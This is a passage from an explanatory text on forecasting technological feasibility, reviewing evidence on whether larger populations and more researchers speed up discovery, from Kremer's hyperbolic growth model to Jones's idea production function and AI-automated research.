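For *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from English Wikipedia. They stopped at 1999 because later innovations may not yet be fully recorded. They found that innovations per head had increased enormously worldwide over the very long run. In the United States the rate rose for two centuries, while in Britain it stagnated after the first industrial revolution.

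This third count suggests a rise, whereas the milestone count is flat and Huebner finds a decline. Relying on Wikipedia could exaggerate the rise if its editors write more about recent inventions than old ones. Buera and colleagues checked their list against patents from recent decades and found no strong bias towards English-speaking countries, but that check can't detect a bias against earlier centuries.

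Their results also suggest that the 2006 explanation is too simple. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than 10% of the world's people produced half of its innovations. World population can therefore be a poor measure of how many people are in a position to invent.

### Total progress and progress per head

In *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, Cowen and Southwood (2019) found that many measures of progress per head were slowing, while measures of total progress were mostly doing well. They think both deserve some weight. Before the industrial revolution, for example, the world came to support many more people while average living standards barely changed, so income per head missed much of the progress.

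For a feasibility date, the total matters most, because one inventor anywhere is enough. The forecaster needs the rate per head to project that total:

**growth in total discoveries ≈ growth in population + growth in discoveries per head**

Over the twentieth century, population grew by about 1.3% a year and Huebner's rate per head fell by about 1.0% a year, so the number of discoveries per year grew by about 0.3% annually. If the rate per head kept falling at that pace, that number would start to decline once population growth dropped below 1% a year. If the rate per head stayed constant, the number would keep growing as long as the population did.

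A forecaster who sees a chart of accelerating discovery should therefore divide by population before drawing conclusions, then repeat the calculation with at least one independent list. Kurzweil's chart and the 2006 post aren't independent, because both use Modis's data. It also helps to leave out roughly the last 25 years, as Buera and colleagues did, and to check whether removing or splitting a few entries changes the trend. The three counts here show different trends even after dividing by population, so none of them justifies assuming steady acceleration or an approaching limit when estimating a feasibility date.

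## Testing whether larger populations discover faster

Counts of discoveries depend on what their compilers choose to include, so economists have looked for a test that doesn't use such counts. Before the industrial revolution, better technology mostly let the land feed more people, so population size roughly tracked the level of technology. If larger populations discover faster, population growth should have sped up as the population rose.

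The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population has more potential inventors. Kuznets added that each person may also invent more in a larger population, because people can specialise and exchange ideas, as they do in cities. Ester Boserup, another economist, thought that crowding leads people to adopt new technology when the old technology can no longer support them all.

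Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), sides with Kuznets and Simon. He argues that if crowding caused technological change, people should have put less effort into new technology as they got richer, but incomes and the pace of technological change rose together. Incomes rose little before the industrial revolution, so his objection is strongest for the last two centuries.

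### Kremer's model

The model adds the inventors of Kuznets and Simon to an older idea from Thomas Malthus, that population grows until it reaches the limit its technology can support. It starts with output:

**Y = A × p^α**

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. The amount of land is fixed and α is less than 1, so twice as many people produce less than twice as much. Dividing by population gives income per person, *y*:

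**y = A × p^(α − 1)**

Since α − 1 is negative, income falls as more people share the land. Population grows when income is above a subsistence level, *s*, and shrinks when it is below. It settles where *y* equals *s*, which gives:

**p = (A / s)^(1 / (1 − α))**

If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The next step brings in the inventors. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and everyone can use each invention. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to population:

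**growth rate of A = g × p**

Here *g* is research productivity. Because *s* stays the same, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology:

**growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)**

If the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too, so growth is hyperbolic.

The prediction applies to the combined population of everyone who shares the same inventions, so it doesn't imply that more populous countries grow faster. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from all over the world.

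Kremer assumes the Malthusian step. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested it by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. To separate the effect of technology on population from the reverse, they used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate, which influenced how early farming began there and how advanced technology later became. More advanced technology led to denser populations. Its effect on income per person was about a tenth as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Incomes that long ago are hard to estimate, but the result supports Kremer's use of population as a record of technology.

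### A million years of population figures

Kremer divided the time from 1 million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the growth rate in each with the population at its start. With population in billions and growth in percent a year, his regression gives:

**growth = 0.524 × population − 0.002**

The constant is close to zero, as the model predicts, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth. If α is two thirds, the coefficient implies that each billion people improve technology by about 0.17% a year.

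The periods range from 10 to 700,000 years. Wars and epidemics average out over a long period, so Kremer also ran the regression with more weight on longer periods. The coefficient barely changed, at 0.504, but the share of variation explained by population fell to 62%. Three other sets of population estimates gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82.

The table compares the unweighted equation with actual growth. The last row uses the 2023 population of 8.06 billion from Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

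| Period | Population at start, billions | Predicted yearly growth | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.43 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.90 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.02 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.45 | 2.33% | 1.81% |
| 1990–2023 | 5.33 | 2.79% | 1.25% |

The equation works reasonably well for 1800 but predicts more than twice the actual growth after 1990. For the 2023 population, it predicts 4.2% growth, or about 340 million more people in a year.

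Kremer attributes the failure to rising income. In the simple model, population adjusts at once to any technological improvement, but there is a limit to how many children real families can have. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person starts to rise. Extra income leads people to have more surviving children when incomes are low but fewer when they are high, partly because education and better wages make parents' time more valuable. Population growth then slows while technology continues to improve.

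Studies of fertility support this pattern, so Kremer has good grounds for it beyond the fact that it makes his model fit the data. But the pattern also means that population growth stopped being a usable measure of technological progress at some point in the twentieth century. The slowdown in population growth since the 1960s is therefore weak evidence against Kuznets and Simon, and forecasters can't use recent population growth as evidence for them either.

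### Did growth speed up before 1700?

A regression covering a million years can fit well because of the data from its last few centuries. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population and extended it to the date when it gave an infinite population, Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, but they thought the curve described growth since about AD 400.

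Kremer's population figures support a smooth acceleration less strongly than his regression suggests. The table shows average growth over longer periods, calculated from those figures.

| Period | Population at start, millions | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 | 0.009% |
| 4000 BC–AD 1 | 7 | 0.080% |
| AD 1–1500 | 170 | 0.061% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1960 | 900 | 0.76% |

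Growth was slightly slower in the third period than in the second, although the third began with 24 times as many people. Kremer divides the same history differently and sees a long-run rise, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.073% a year from then to 1600.

Kremer's comparison depends on his figure for the population in the year 1. He uses 170 million, but the estimates in his appendix include 133 million and 300 million. With 300 million, growth would be 0.043% before the year 1 and 0.037% after it, so the acceleration would disappear. Estimates for earlier dates vary even more. For 4000 BC, one of his sources gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million.

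The researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the relationship with a more flexible equation:

**growth rate of p = a × p^b**

If *b* is 0, growth is exponential. If *b* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to population, as in Kremer's simple model. Garfinkel started in 10,000 BC and added one period at a time. Until about 1750, *b* was significantly below 1 but not significantly above 0. Giving long periods more weight made *b* significantly positive for most of that time, but mainly because of one data point, the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC.

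Garfinkel also pointed out that a single jump in growth can look like a hyperbola in this kind of test. If the population had stayed constant until 1700 and then grown by 2% a year, a regression over the whole period would still show growth rising with population. He thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies may each have had their own typical pace of growth, with transitions between them.

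Radiocarbon dating provides a check that doesn't rely on guesses about ancient population sizes. Archaeologists count dated remains, such as charcoal and human bones, and treat a larger number as a sign of more people. In many regions the counts rise quickly around the time intensive farming began and then level off or fall, which looks more like separate bursts than steady acceleration. But remains decay, and people who start farming also leave different kinds of remains, so changes in the count may not match changes in population.

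David Roodman, who has built his own model of long-run growth, replied that the important question is whether *b* is above 0, because any positive value, even one below 1, makes growth faster than exponential. He estimates *b* at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, which means doubling output raises its growth rate by 46%. He also objected that nobody can say which curve fits better without a theory of how random errors behave, and he credited Kremer with testing for this.

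Kremer's tests only partly support the idea that larger populations discover faster. In his weighted regression, a statistic that should be near 2 when errors are independent is 0.84, so errors in neighbouring periods tend to have the same sign. Roodman's model also underpredicts the industrial revolution. When fitted to data up to 1700, it put the chance of output as high as that of 1820 at only about one in ten. He accepts that growth may have come in episodes.

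Paul Christiano, another researcher in this debate, agreed that the early figures are too noisy to show much. He still favoured a model of gradual acceleration with large random swings, because it needs fewer assumptions than a model with several separate eras and fits the data after 1500, which are better. Such swings could produce bursts like those in the radiocarbon record.

Two physics-based studies from 2025 found that the hyperbola fits only recent centuries. Yakovenko describes growth as exponential until about 3000 BC and somewhat faster than exponential until 1700. From 1700 to 2000 it was close to hyperbolic, and it has slowed since. His equations have the form:

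**growth rate = constant + coefficient × population**

With population in billions and growth in percent a year, the coefficient is 0.09 before 1700 and 0.38 afterwards. Each extra billion people was therefore associated with about four times as much extra growth after 1700 as before. Yakovenko attributes the increase to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) reaches a similar result from 206 population figures. It finds hyperbolic growth only in the first 290 years of the industrial era and a different pattern in the last six decades. The figures come from smoothing scattered older estimates, so they contain less independent information than 206 separate estimates would. Neither study measures inventions, and both would have found the same patterns if coal or trade, rather than a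 larger number of inventors, had raised population growth.

If the link between population and growth became four times stronger around 1700, a forecaster can't assume that research productivity has been constant throughout human history. Kremer himself thought it might have risen during the Industrial Revolution.

### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's second test compares places instead of periods. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If they all started with the same technology and population density, the largest had the most potential inventors and should have progressed fastest.

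| Region | People per km² around 1500 | Population around 1500 | Land area, km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 4.85 | 407 million | 84 million |
| Americas | 0.36 | 14 million | 38.4 million |
| Australia | 0.026 | 200,000 | 7.7 million |
| Tasmania | 0.018 to 0.074 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 68,000 |
| Flinders Island | 0 | 0 | 680 |

In 1500, larger landmasses had more advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked several Australian tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

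Four inhabited regions can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so if technology has nothing to do with land area, the chance of this order is 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120. The test also bears on Boserup's theory, because if every region began equally crowded, crowding alone doesn't explain why the largest would pull ahead.

That chance is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is, because larger landmasses tend to have other advantages. They are likely to have more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which Ashraf and Galor use to explain why some regions developed earlier. The Old World could have led for that reason even if population had no effect on invention. With only five regions, a statistical analysis can't separate the two explanations.

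The population densities fit Kremer's model less well than the technology does. Tasmania's density range overlaps Australia's and extends well above it, although Kremer notes that more than half of Australia is dry desert. When he used the model to calculate expected densities, he needed a coefficient of 3.35 on the scale of his regression to match the Old World, more than six times the 0.524 he had found. With that value, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure.

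Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including that the population estimate for 10,000 BC may be too low. The calculation is also extremely sensitive to its starting point, because a hyperbola rises steeply near its end. The order of the regions is therefore better evidence for his theory than the size of the gaps between them.

Contact between populations may matter as much as their size. After Britain lost its land bridge to the Continent around 5500 BC, it fell behind technologically, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking. Britain's population was small, but renewed contact gave it access to the inventions of a much larger one.

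### Tools in small societies

Anthropologists have studied the related question of whether larger societies have more complex tools. Joseph Henrich used Tasmania as a leading example. According to *On the antiquity of language*, he argued that only a larger population has enough variety and division of labour to maintain the quality of its skills.

Suppose, for illustration, that each learner has a 2% chance of becoming as good as the best toolmaker. With 10 learners, there is an 82% chance that none will, in which case the best version of the skill disappears when the toolmaker dies. With 200 learners, the chance that none will is about 2%. A small society can lose technology this way even if its people are as clever as their neighbours.

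Results from surveys of real societies conflict. *On the antiquity of language* cites Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's work on Oceania as evidence of a close connection between population and cultural complexity. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, examined 40 farming and herding groups. The larger groups had more tools, and their tools were more complex. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an analysis of hunter-gatherers that found no support for an effect of population size.

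The same paper disputes the story of Tasmania's decline. According to a review of the archaeological record that it cites, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, such as stone tools, clothes and canoes. Losing one kind of tool may mean people no longer needed it. Kremer also notes that Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, long after their isolation began.

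Experiments can vary group size while keeping the climate and the available materials the same. Maxime Derex and colleagues found that group size affects how well people maintain a simple or complex technology. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that these experiments don't test whether technology becomes more complex in larger groups. Maintaining existing technology is part of progress, but someone forecasting new inventions is more interested in what groups add.

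*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment that did look for improvement. Participants made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations only when each participant saw the planes of one earlier participant. Those who saw more people's planes had access to better ones, but may have had too much to remember. Copying paper planes from up to four people is very different from learning a trade in a town, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of population on that scale, but it does show that access to more people's work doesn't automatically lead to better designs.

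Some of the disagreement is about what "complexity" means. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* notes that different models define it by how useful a skill is, how hard it is to copy accurately or how many parts it has. Population could affect one of these without affecting the others; for example, a society's canoes might keep all their parts but be less well built.

Population size alone can also be misleading. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* models how skills pass between people and shows that the number who effectively contribute to a tradition can be much smaller than the population, for example when many learners copy one teacher. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models separate groups that combine their inventions when people migrate between them, which produces ideas that neither group had. These models help explain why studies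 that compare only population size get mixed results. They also suggest that better communication could speed up discovery without population growth.

*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) models a loop like Kremer's, in which a denser population accumulates more culture and more culture supports a denser population. In this model, the loop may fail to take hold in a new region if too few people get there. That would fit a history of stagnation and sudden bursts, but the model assumes the loop, so it isn't evidence that the loop exists.

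### How much came from population?

Discovery could also have sped up because knowledge makes further discoveries easier, even without population growth. Kremer calculated that for this alone to explain the population figures, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level, so doubling the level would make growth eight times as fast. He thinks technology did about double after the Second World War, but growth did not speed up anywhere near eightfold. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century and certainly did not pass 3.5% in the twentieth.

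Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, estimated how much each cause contributed. His simulation begins in 25,000 BC and produces ideas according to:

**new ideas = δ × L^0.75 × A^0.5**

*L* is the number of people looking for ideas, *A* is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. Doubling *L* raises the output of new ideas by only 68%, because some people find the same things. Doubling *A* also raises output, but by less than 100%.

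The number of people looking for new ideas depends on population size and on the share of output that goes to inventors. Jones treats this share as a measure of property rights and other institutions that let inventors profit from their work. The table shows the factor by which each influence had multiplied the yearly number of ideas since the period from 25,000 to 10,000 BC.

| Influence | 1500–1900 | Twentieth century |
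|---|---|---|
| Larger population | 38 | 108 |
| Greater rewards for inventors | 39 | 245 |
| Existing ideas | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| All three multiplied | about 3,800 | about 110,000 |

Population and rewards contributed about equally up to 1900, but rewards had more influence in the twentieth century. When Jones kept rewards at their nineteenth-century level, the industrial revolution in his simulation came more than 300 years later.

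Jones had no historical data on these rewards. He set them at 5% of output for the twentieth century and calculated the earlier values that would make the simulated population match the real one. The factor of 245 therefore includes anything else that made people more inventive, such as schooling, printing or scientific methods. It could also include errors in the population estimates.

Some of the calculated values are hard to believe. In 10 of the simulation's 24 intervals the reward is zero, meaning that nobody discovers anything. One of these gaps, from 500 BC to AD 600, includes Euclid's geometry. The exact split between population and rewards is therefore very uncertain. But population alone leaves a very large part of the simulated increase unexplained, which is consistent with the evidence that the link between population and growth became much stronger around 1700.

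In the model, the share of output paid to inventors equals the share of workers who look for ideas. The factor of 245 therefore corresponds to a rise of about 1,500 times in that share, from roughly one worker in 30,000 to one in 20. A population that has stopped growing could still discover faster by moving more people into research, but only until there are no more people to move.

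## Projecting discovery from the number of researchers

According to figures in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?*, the American population has grown about 2.5-fold since 1930 and the number of researchers about 25-fold, so the number of researchers per person has risen about tenfold. A projection of discovery from population alone would have missed most of the increase in researchers. World population growth, meanwhile, has slowed since the 1960s.

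Counting researchers instead of people doesn't solve the problem, because progress hasn't kept pace with the number of researchers. The American economy was growing by about 2% a year in 1930. If growth had risen in line with the number of researchers, it would now be about 50% a year. Growth has stayed roughly steady, so the percentage improvement per researcher must have fallen a long way. A projection needs an estimate of how fast the improvement per researcher falls.

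### Jones's equation for new ideas

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a more general form of the equation from his simulation of early history. Leaving out duplicated work for now, it is:

**new ideas per year = δ × R × A^φ**

*R* is the number of researchers, *A* the level of technology and δ a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth of technology:

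**growth rate of A = δ × R / A^(1 − φ)**

The table shows what happens when technology doubles.

| φ | What one researcher adds, in absolute terms | Researchers needed for the same percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twice as much | The same number |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 1.4 times as many |
| 0 | The same amount | Twice as many |
| −2 | A quarter as much | 8 times as many |

Kremer's model has a φ of 1, so a constant number of inventors produces constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, the number of researchers must keep rising to hold growth steady.

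For growth to stay constant, *R* and *A*^(1 − φ) have to rise at the same rate. If researchers increase at a rate *n* and technology at a rate *g*, then *A*^(1 − φ) grows at (1 − φ) × *g*. Setting this equal to *n* gives the long-run growth of technology:

**g = n / (1 − φ)**

Jones takes his value of φ from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), whose case studies put 1 − φ at about 3, so φ is about −2. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, the estimate of 1 − φ drops to about 2, but the estimate of long-run growth rises only from a third of *n* to about three eighths.

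Suppose technology is now growing by 1% a year and φ is −2. The equation then simplifies to:

**A³ = 1 + 0.03 × E**

*A* starts at 1, and *E* is all the research done from now on, measured in years of work by today's researchers. If their number stays constant, *E* is 50 after 50 years. Technology is 50% better when *A* reaches 1.5, which makes *A*³ 3.375. That takes 2.375/0.03, or 79 years of work by today's researchers.

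| Growth in researchers, *n* | Long-run growth of technology | Years until 10% better | Years until 50% better | Years until twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.33% a year | 10 | 58 | 120 |
| 0 | Falls towards zero, without a ceiling | 11 | 79 | 233 |
| −0.5% a year | Falls towards zero, with a ceiling | 11 | 101 | Never |

The formula *n*/(1 − φ) works only when *n* is positive. In the last row, it would give −0.17% a year, which would mean that people were forgetting what they knew. A workforce that shrinks by 0.5% a year for ever does a total of 1/0.005 = 200 years' worth of research at today's rate, so *A*³ can't exceed 7 and technology can't become more than 91% better than it is now.

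Growth in the number of researchers hardly matters for an invention that needs a 10% advance in technology, but it determines whether an invention that needs technology to double ever arrives. The projected dates are averages at best, because an invention can come well before or after the general level of technology would suggest.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured the decline

Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so they calculate productivity by dividing growth by research effort. Crawford explains in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that they measure effort for computer chips by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, which also rises when a laboratory spends more on equipment.

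The effective number of researchers working on chips was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

The table also includes results for other fields, from a summary by the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, and a rounded figure for the whole economy, from Slate Star Codex.

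| Field | Increase in effective researchers | Progress over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Density doubled about every two years |
| Corn and soybeans | Almost 24-fold | Soybean yields grew about 1% a year, corn yields about 3% |
| Cotton and wheat | 6- to 10-fold | Yields kept growing |
| Medicine | Almost 16-fold | Life expectancy rose about two years per decade |
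| US economy, about 90 years | 25-fold | Growth roughly steady |

Bloom and colleagues also examined about 15,000 American companies. Research productivity fell by 9% a year, so after 30 years the companies would have needed 15 times as many researchers to grow at the same rate. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews this study with other evidence and agrees that improvements in many fields take more and more research effort.

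An 18-fold increase sounds worse than a 6-fold one, but chips also improved far more than wheat. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling raised the research needed to keep up the pace by only about 14%:

**18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14**

That corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. For the whole economy, a φ of −2 means that each doubling of technology raises the research needed eightfold. A forecaster should therefore estimate φ for the specific field whenever it has decent records, and reserve the economy-wide value for technologies that draw on many fields.

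### The dispute over percentage growth

Some critics think the fall in research productivity results from how the study defines it. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early draft, questions the use of percentage growth per researcher as the benchmark. The number of transistors on a chip and the number of people working on chips both rose exponentially, and comparing the two directly shows no sign of a problem.

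Michael Webb, one of the study's four economists, answered this objection at a conference, according to Slate Star Codex. He thinks of a discovery as a percentage improvement. For example, a new material might let 5% more transistors fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. If each discovery improves a technology by 5%, then a constant number of discoveries per researcher should bring constant percentage growth per researcher.

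The choice of measure doesn't have to change the forecast. Suppose a battery's performance doubled three times in 30 years, while the number of researchers also doubled three times, from 100 to 800. Percentage growth per researcher fell to an eighth, but the absolute improvement per researcher stayed the same, so φ is 0. The forecaster wants to know when performance will reach four times today's level. If the number of researchers keeps doubling every ten years, it will take 20 years. If the number stays at 800, each year adds the same absolute amount, about 6.9% of today's performance, and the wait is:

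**300% / 6.9% ≈ 43 years**

People who say research productivity has collapsed and people who say it hasn't changed should both give this answer, because both are describing a φ of 0.

The objection to percentages also matters more in some fields than in others. A chip researcher today adds far more transistors than one in 1971, so the decline in research productivity for chips does depend on measuring in percentages. In the economy as a whole, with a φ of −2, each researcher adds less than before even in absolute terms.

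Slate Star Codex accepts the decline but argues that it is unsurprising. If medical progress had kept pace with the number of medical researchers since 1930, life expectancy would have been rising by a year every year by about 1955, and nobody would have died of old age since. The post considers three explanations. Universities may have become worse places to do research. A few brilliant people may make most discoveries and already work in their fields, so hiring more researchers adds little. The third explanation, which the post favours, is that people make the easy discoveries first. For example, one man discovered phosphorus in urine in the 1670s, while discovering element 117 took an isotope from a reactor in Tennessee, two Russian research centres and an international team of theorists.

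Later researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, points out that inventing the stirrup took some knowledge of horses, leather and iron, while developing a Covid vaccine took doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. Nobody can master all of it, so researchers spend more of their time coordinating with each other. He adds that the average researcher is getting older.

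Fort and colleagues offer a different reading. They found that patents per unit of research had risen at American firms and that the link between a firm's patents and its growth had stayed fairly stable. The decline was in growth unrelated to patenting. This matters for a feasibility date because, if they are right, inventions may keep coming at the old pace even while firms grow more slowly for a given amount of research. But patents are a loose measure of ideas, and the figures for chips and crops measure physical performance, which doesn't depend on how fast firms grow.

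Crawford argues that harder discoveries don't have to slow progress. Ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, but growth sped up anyway because the number of researchers and the quality of their tools rose faster than the difficulty. New fields also open up as old ones yield less, as computing did in the twentieth century. This is a good reason not to project the decline of one field onto all of technology. But research productivity also fell across the whole economy, which includes computing and every other new field. The earlier acceleration also came with a growing population, and forecasters can't count on that growth for much longer.

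### If the population shrinks

A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to keep its size. Jones cites United Nations figures from 2019 of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. He considers what happens if birth rates become this low worldwide and the population falls by 1% a year forever, with technology initially growing by 1% a year.

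If φ is 1, income per person eventually levels off at about 2.7 times its present level. With values based on Bloom and colleagues, it levels off only 60 to 90% above the present. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. A population that stays the same size, even a small one, avoids this stagnation because it keeps adding ideas without limit, though ever more slowly.

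He estimates that reaching half of the eventual gain takes 85 to 133 years, but those figures correspond to a population decline of 0.5% a year. At a 1% decline, his formula gives 49 to 73 years. In either case the slowdown is gradual, and most technology forecasts cover a shorter period.

Waiting may make the decline harder to reverse. In a version of the model where people choose their family size, policies that encourage births can restore lasting growth if governments adopt them early. Once technology is growing by less than about 0.1% a year, additional people add so little to each other's incomes that even the best policy under the model's assumptions ends in stagnation. This threshold depends on the value assigned to future people in the model, so it is much less certain than the basic arithmetic. Jones says none of these results is a forecast. Death rates could fall, for instance,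 or groups with large families could become a bigger share of the population.

### Finding more researchers

Research can grow for a long time in a shrinking population if a larger share of people do it. In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky quotes an estimate from another paper by Jones that population growth contributed only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth in American incomes. The rest came from more schooling, a larger share of people in research and better use of talent. None of these can rise forever, and once they stop, the model predicts growth of 0.3% a year.

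They may not stop soon. In the same paper Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or about one in 700. Suppose the population falls by 0.5% a year and the number of researchers has to grow by 1%. The share doing research then has to rise by 1.5% a year. Starting from one in 700, the time until one person in 20 is a researcher is:

**ln(700 / 20) / 0.015 ≈ 237 years**

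Keeping up the American pace of the past ninety years, about 3.6% a year, would use up the same reserve in 87 years.

China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and many of those people never get the chance to do research. Women were under 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still under 12% in 2016. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. Jones also cites research finding that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, and that girls and children from poor neighbourhoods have less contact with inventors even when their maths scores are equally good.

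The calculation assumes that the new researchers are as good as current ones. That is plausible for people whom poverty or discrimination has kept out of research, but less so for people in rich countries who could have become researchers but chose other work. Kenny expects growth to slow despite wider opportunity, partly because education levels in rich countries are rising much more slowly than they used to.

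Better tools justify raising a projection of discovery based on past data only if they improve faster than they did in the past. Scientists have moved from slide rules to computers, and Crawford notes that such improvements are already part of the historical record.

### Later discoveries or worse lives?

In 1968 the economist Edmund Phelps wrote that he wouldn't want to rerun history with half as many people, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc (2024) replies in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* that a world with half the people would probably get its Mozart later, and that only half as many people would live through each year of waiting.

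Suppose a cure for a disease takes 400 billion person-years of effort. A population of 8 billion finds it in 50 years, and a population of 4 billion finds it in 100. Either way, people live 400 billion person-years without the cure, so population size changes the date of the discovery but not how many people live and die before it.

The two effects cancel exactly only if doubling the number of researchers doubles their yearly progress. If researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, a smaller population makes more progress per researcher, and the average life in it is slightly better. If knowledge gets lost over time, a larger population is better, because more people use each idea before it disappears. Kuruc finds that plausible rates of loss probably don't outweigh the duplication. A larger population would also be better if an asteroid were due on a fixed date, because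 more people would live and make discoveries before it struck.

Kuruc compares lives by their place in the order of history to judge whether a late discovery is a loss for humanity as a whole. For someone already alive, a falling population still means fewer discoveries before they die. His argument also doesn't change the feasibility forecast, in which the cure arrives 50 years later in the smaller population.

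### AI systems as researchers

These projections assume that researchers are people. Jones says artificial intelligence is one way living standards could keep rising while the population shrinks. If AI systems can do research, the growth rate *n* depends on the supply of chips and electricity as well as on births and schooling. Crawford adds that each new copy of an AI system would start fully trained, whereas every human researcher must spend years catching up. He gives no data for this, and the benefit depends on how good the copies are, since a million average AI researchers may add little if a few exceptional people make most discoveries.

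A simple extension of the equation shows when automation would change growth dramatically. Suppose machines do a share α of research tasks, and the number of machines grows as fast as the economy, at *g* + *n*. Total research effort then grows at *n* + α*g*. Setting this equal to (1 − φ)*g* gives:

**g = n / (1 − φ − α)**

As α approaches 1 − φ, the denominator approaches zero and growth becomes explosive. Karnofsky quotes the same condition from Jones. If φ is 0.5, automating half of research is enough. If φ is −2, α would have to reach 3, but it can't exceed 1. With *n* at 1%, full automation would then raise long-run growth only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

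The second result is probably too pessimistic about fully automated research. It assumes that the number of machines grows only as fast as the economy, but the number of AI researchers could grow much faster if chips became cheaper and AI programs needed fewer of them. The value of φ also comes from the past performance of human researchers, and it may be different for AI research itself.

There is little evidence from 2026 on how far this has gone. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. It can't be used as α in the equation, because leading supervised work isn't the same as doing it without people. It also covers only one company, whose research is done largely on computers, where AI faces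 the fewest physical obstacles.

AI research would sustain itself without more human researchers if each improvement in AI sped up the work enough for the next improvement to come at least as soon. Cunningham and co-authors estimated in 2026 that this effect is not yet strong enough. Their estimate is compatible with Anthropic's figure because AI can do a growing share of the work while people still limit the pace.

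Similarly, in the software projects that Demirer and colleagues studied, AI raised coding activity far more than releases. Laboratory research is further limited by how long experiments take. Adding researchers does not shorten a battery test that charges and discharges a cell a thousand times.

In the battery example, 800 researchers needed 43 years to quadruple performance. If AI did the work of another 1,600, the wait would fall to about 14 years. But suppose half of the 43 years consists of tests that can't run faster or side by side. Tripling the researchers then shortens only the other half:

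**21.7 + 21.7 / 3 ≈ 29 years**

Even an unlimited number of AI researchers couldn't bring the date closer than about 22 years, unless they found a way to learn the same things from shorter tests.

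## Combining a feasibility date with an adoption lag

A forecaster can combine several possible feasibility dates with several possible lags by listing every pair. Suppose a technology becomes feasible in 2030, 2035 or 2045, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The lag until half of all firms use it is 3, 10 or 25 years, with the same three probabilities. If the lag doesn't depend on the feasibility date, the probability of each pair is the date's probability times the lag's probability. For example, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the technology becomes feasible in 2030 and reaches half of all firms 3 years later, in 2033.

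| Feasible in | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 (30%) | 2033: 9% | 2040: 12% | 2055: 9% |
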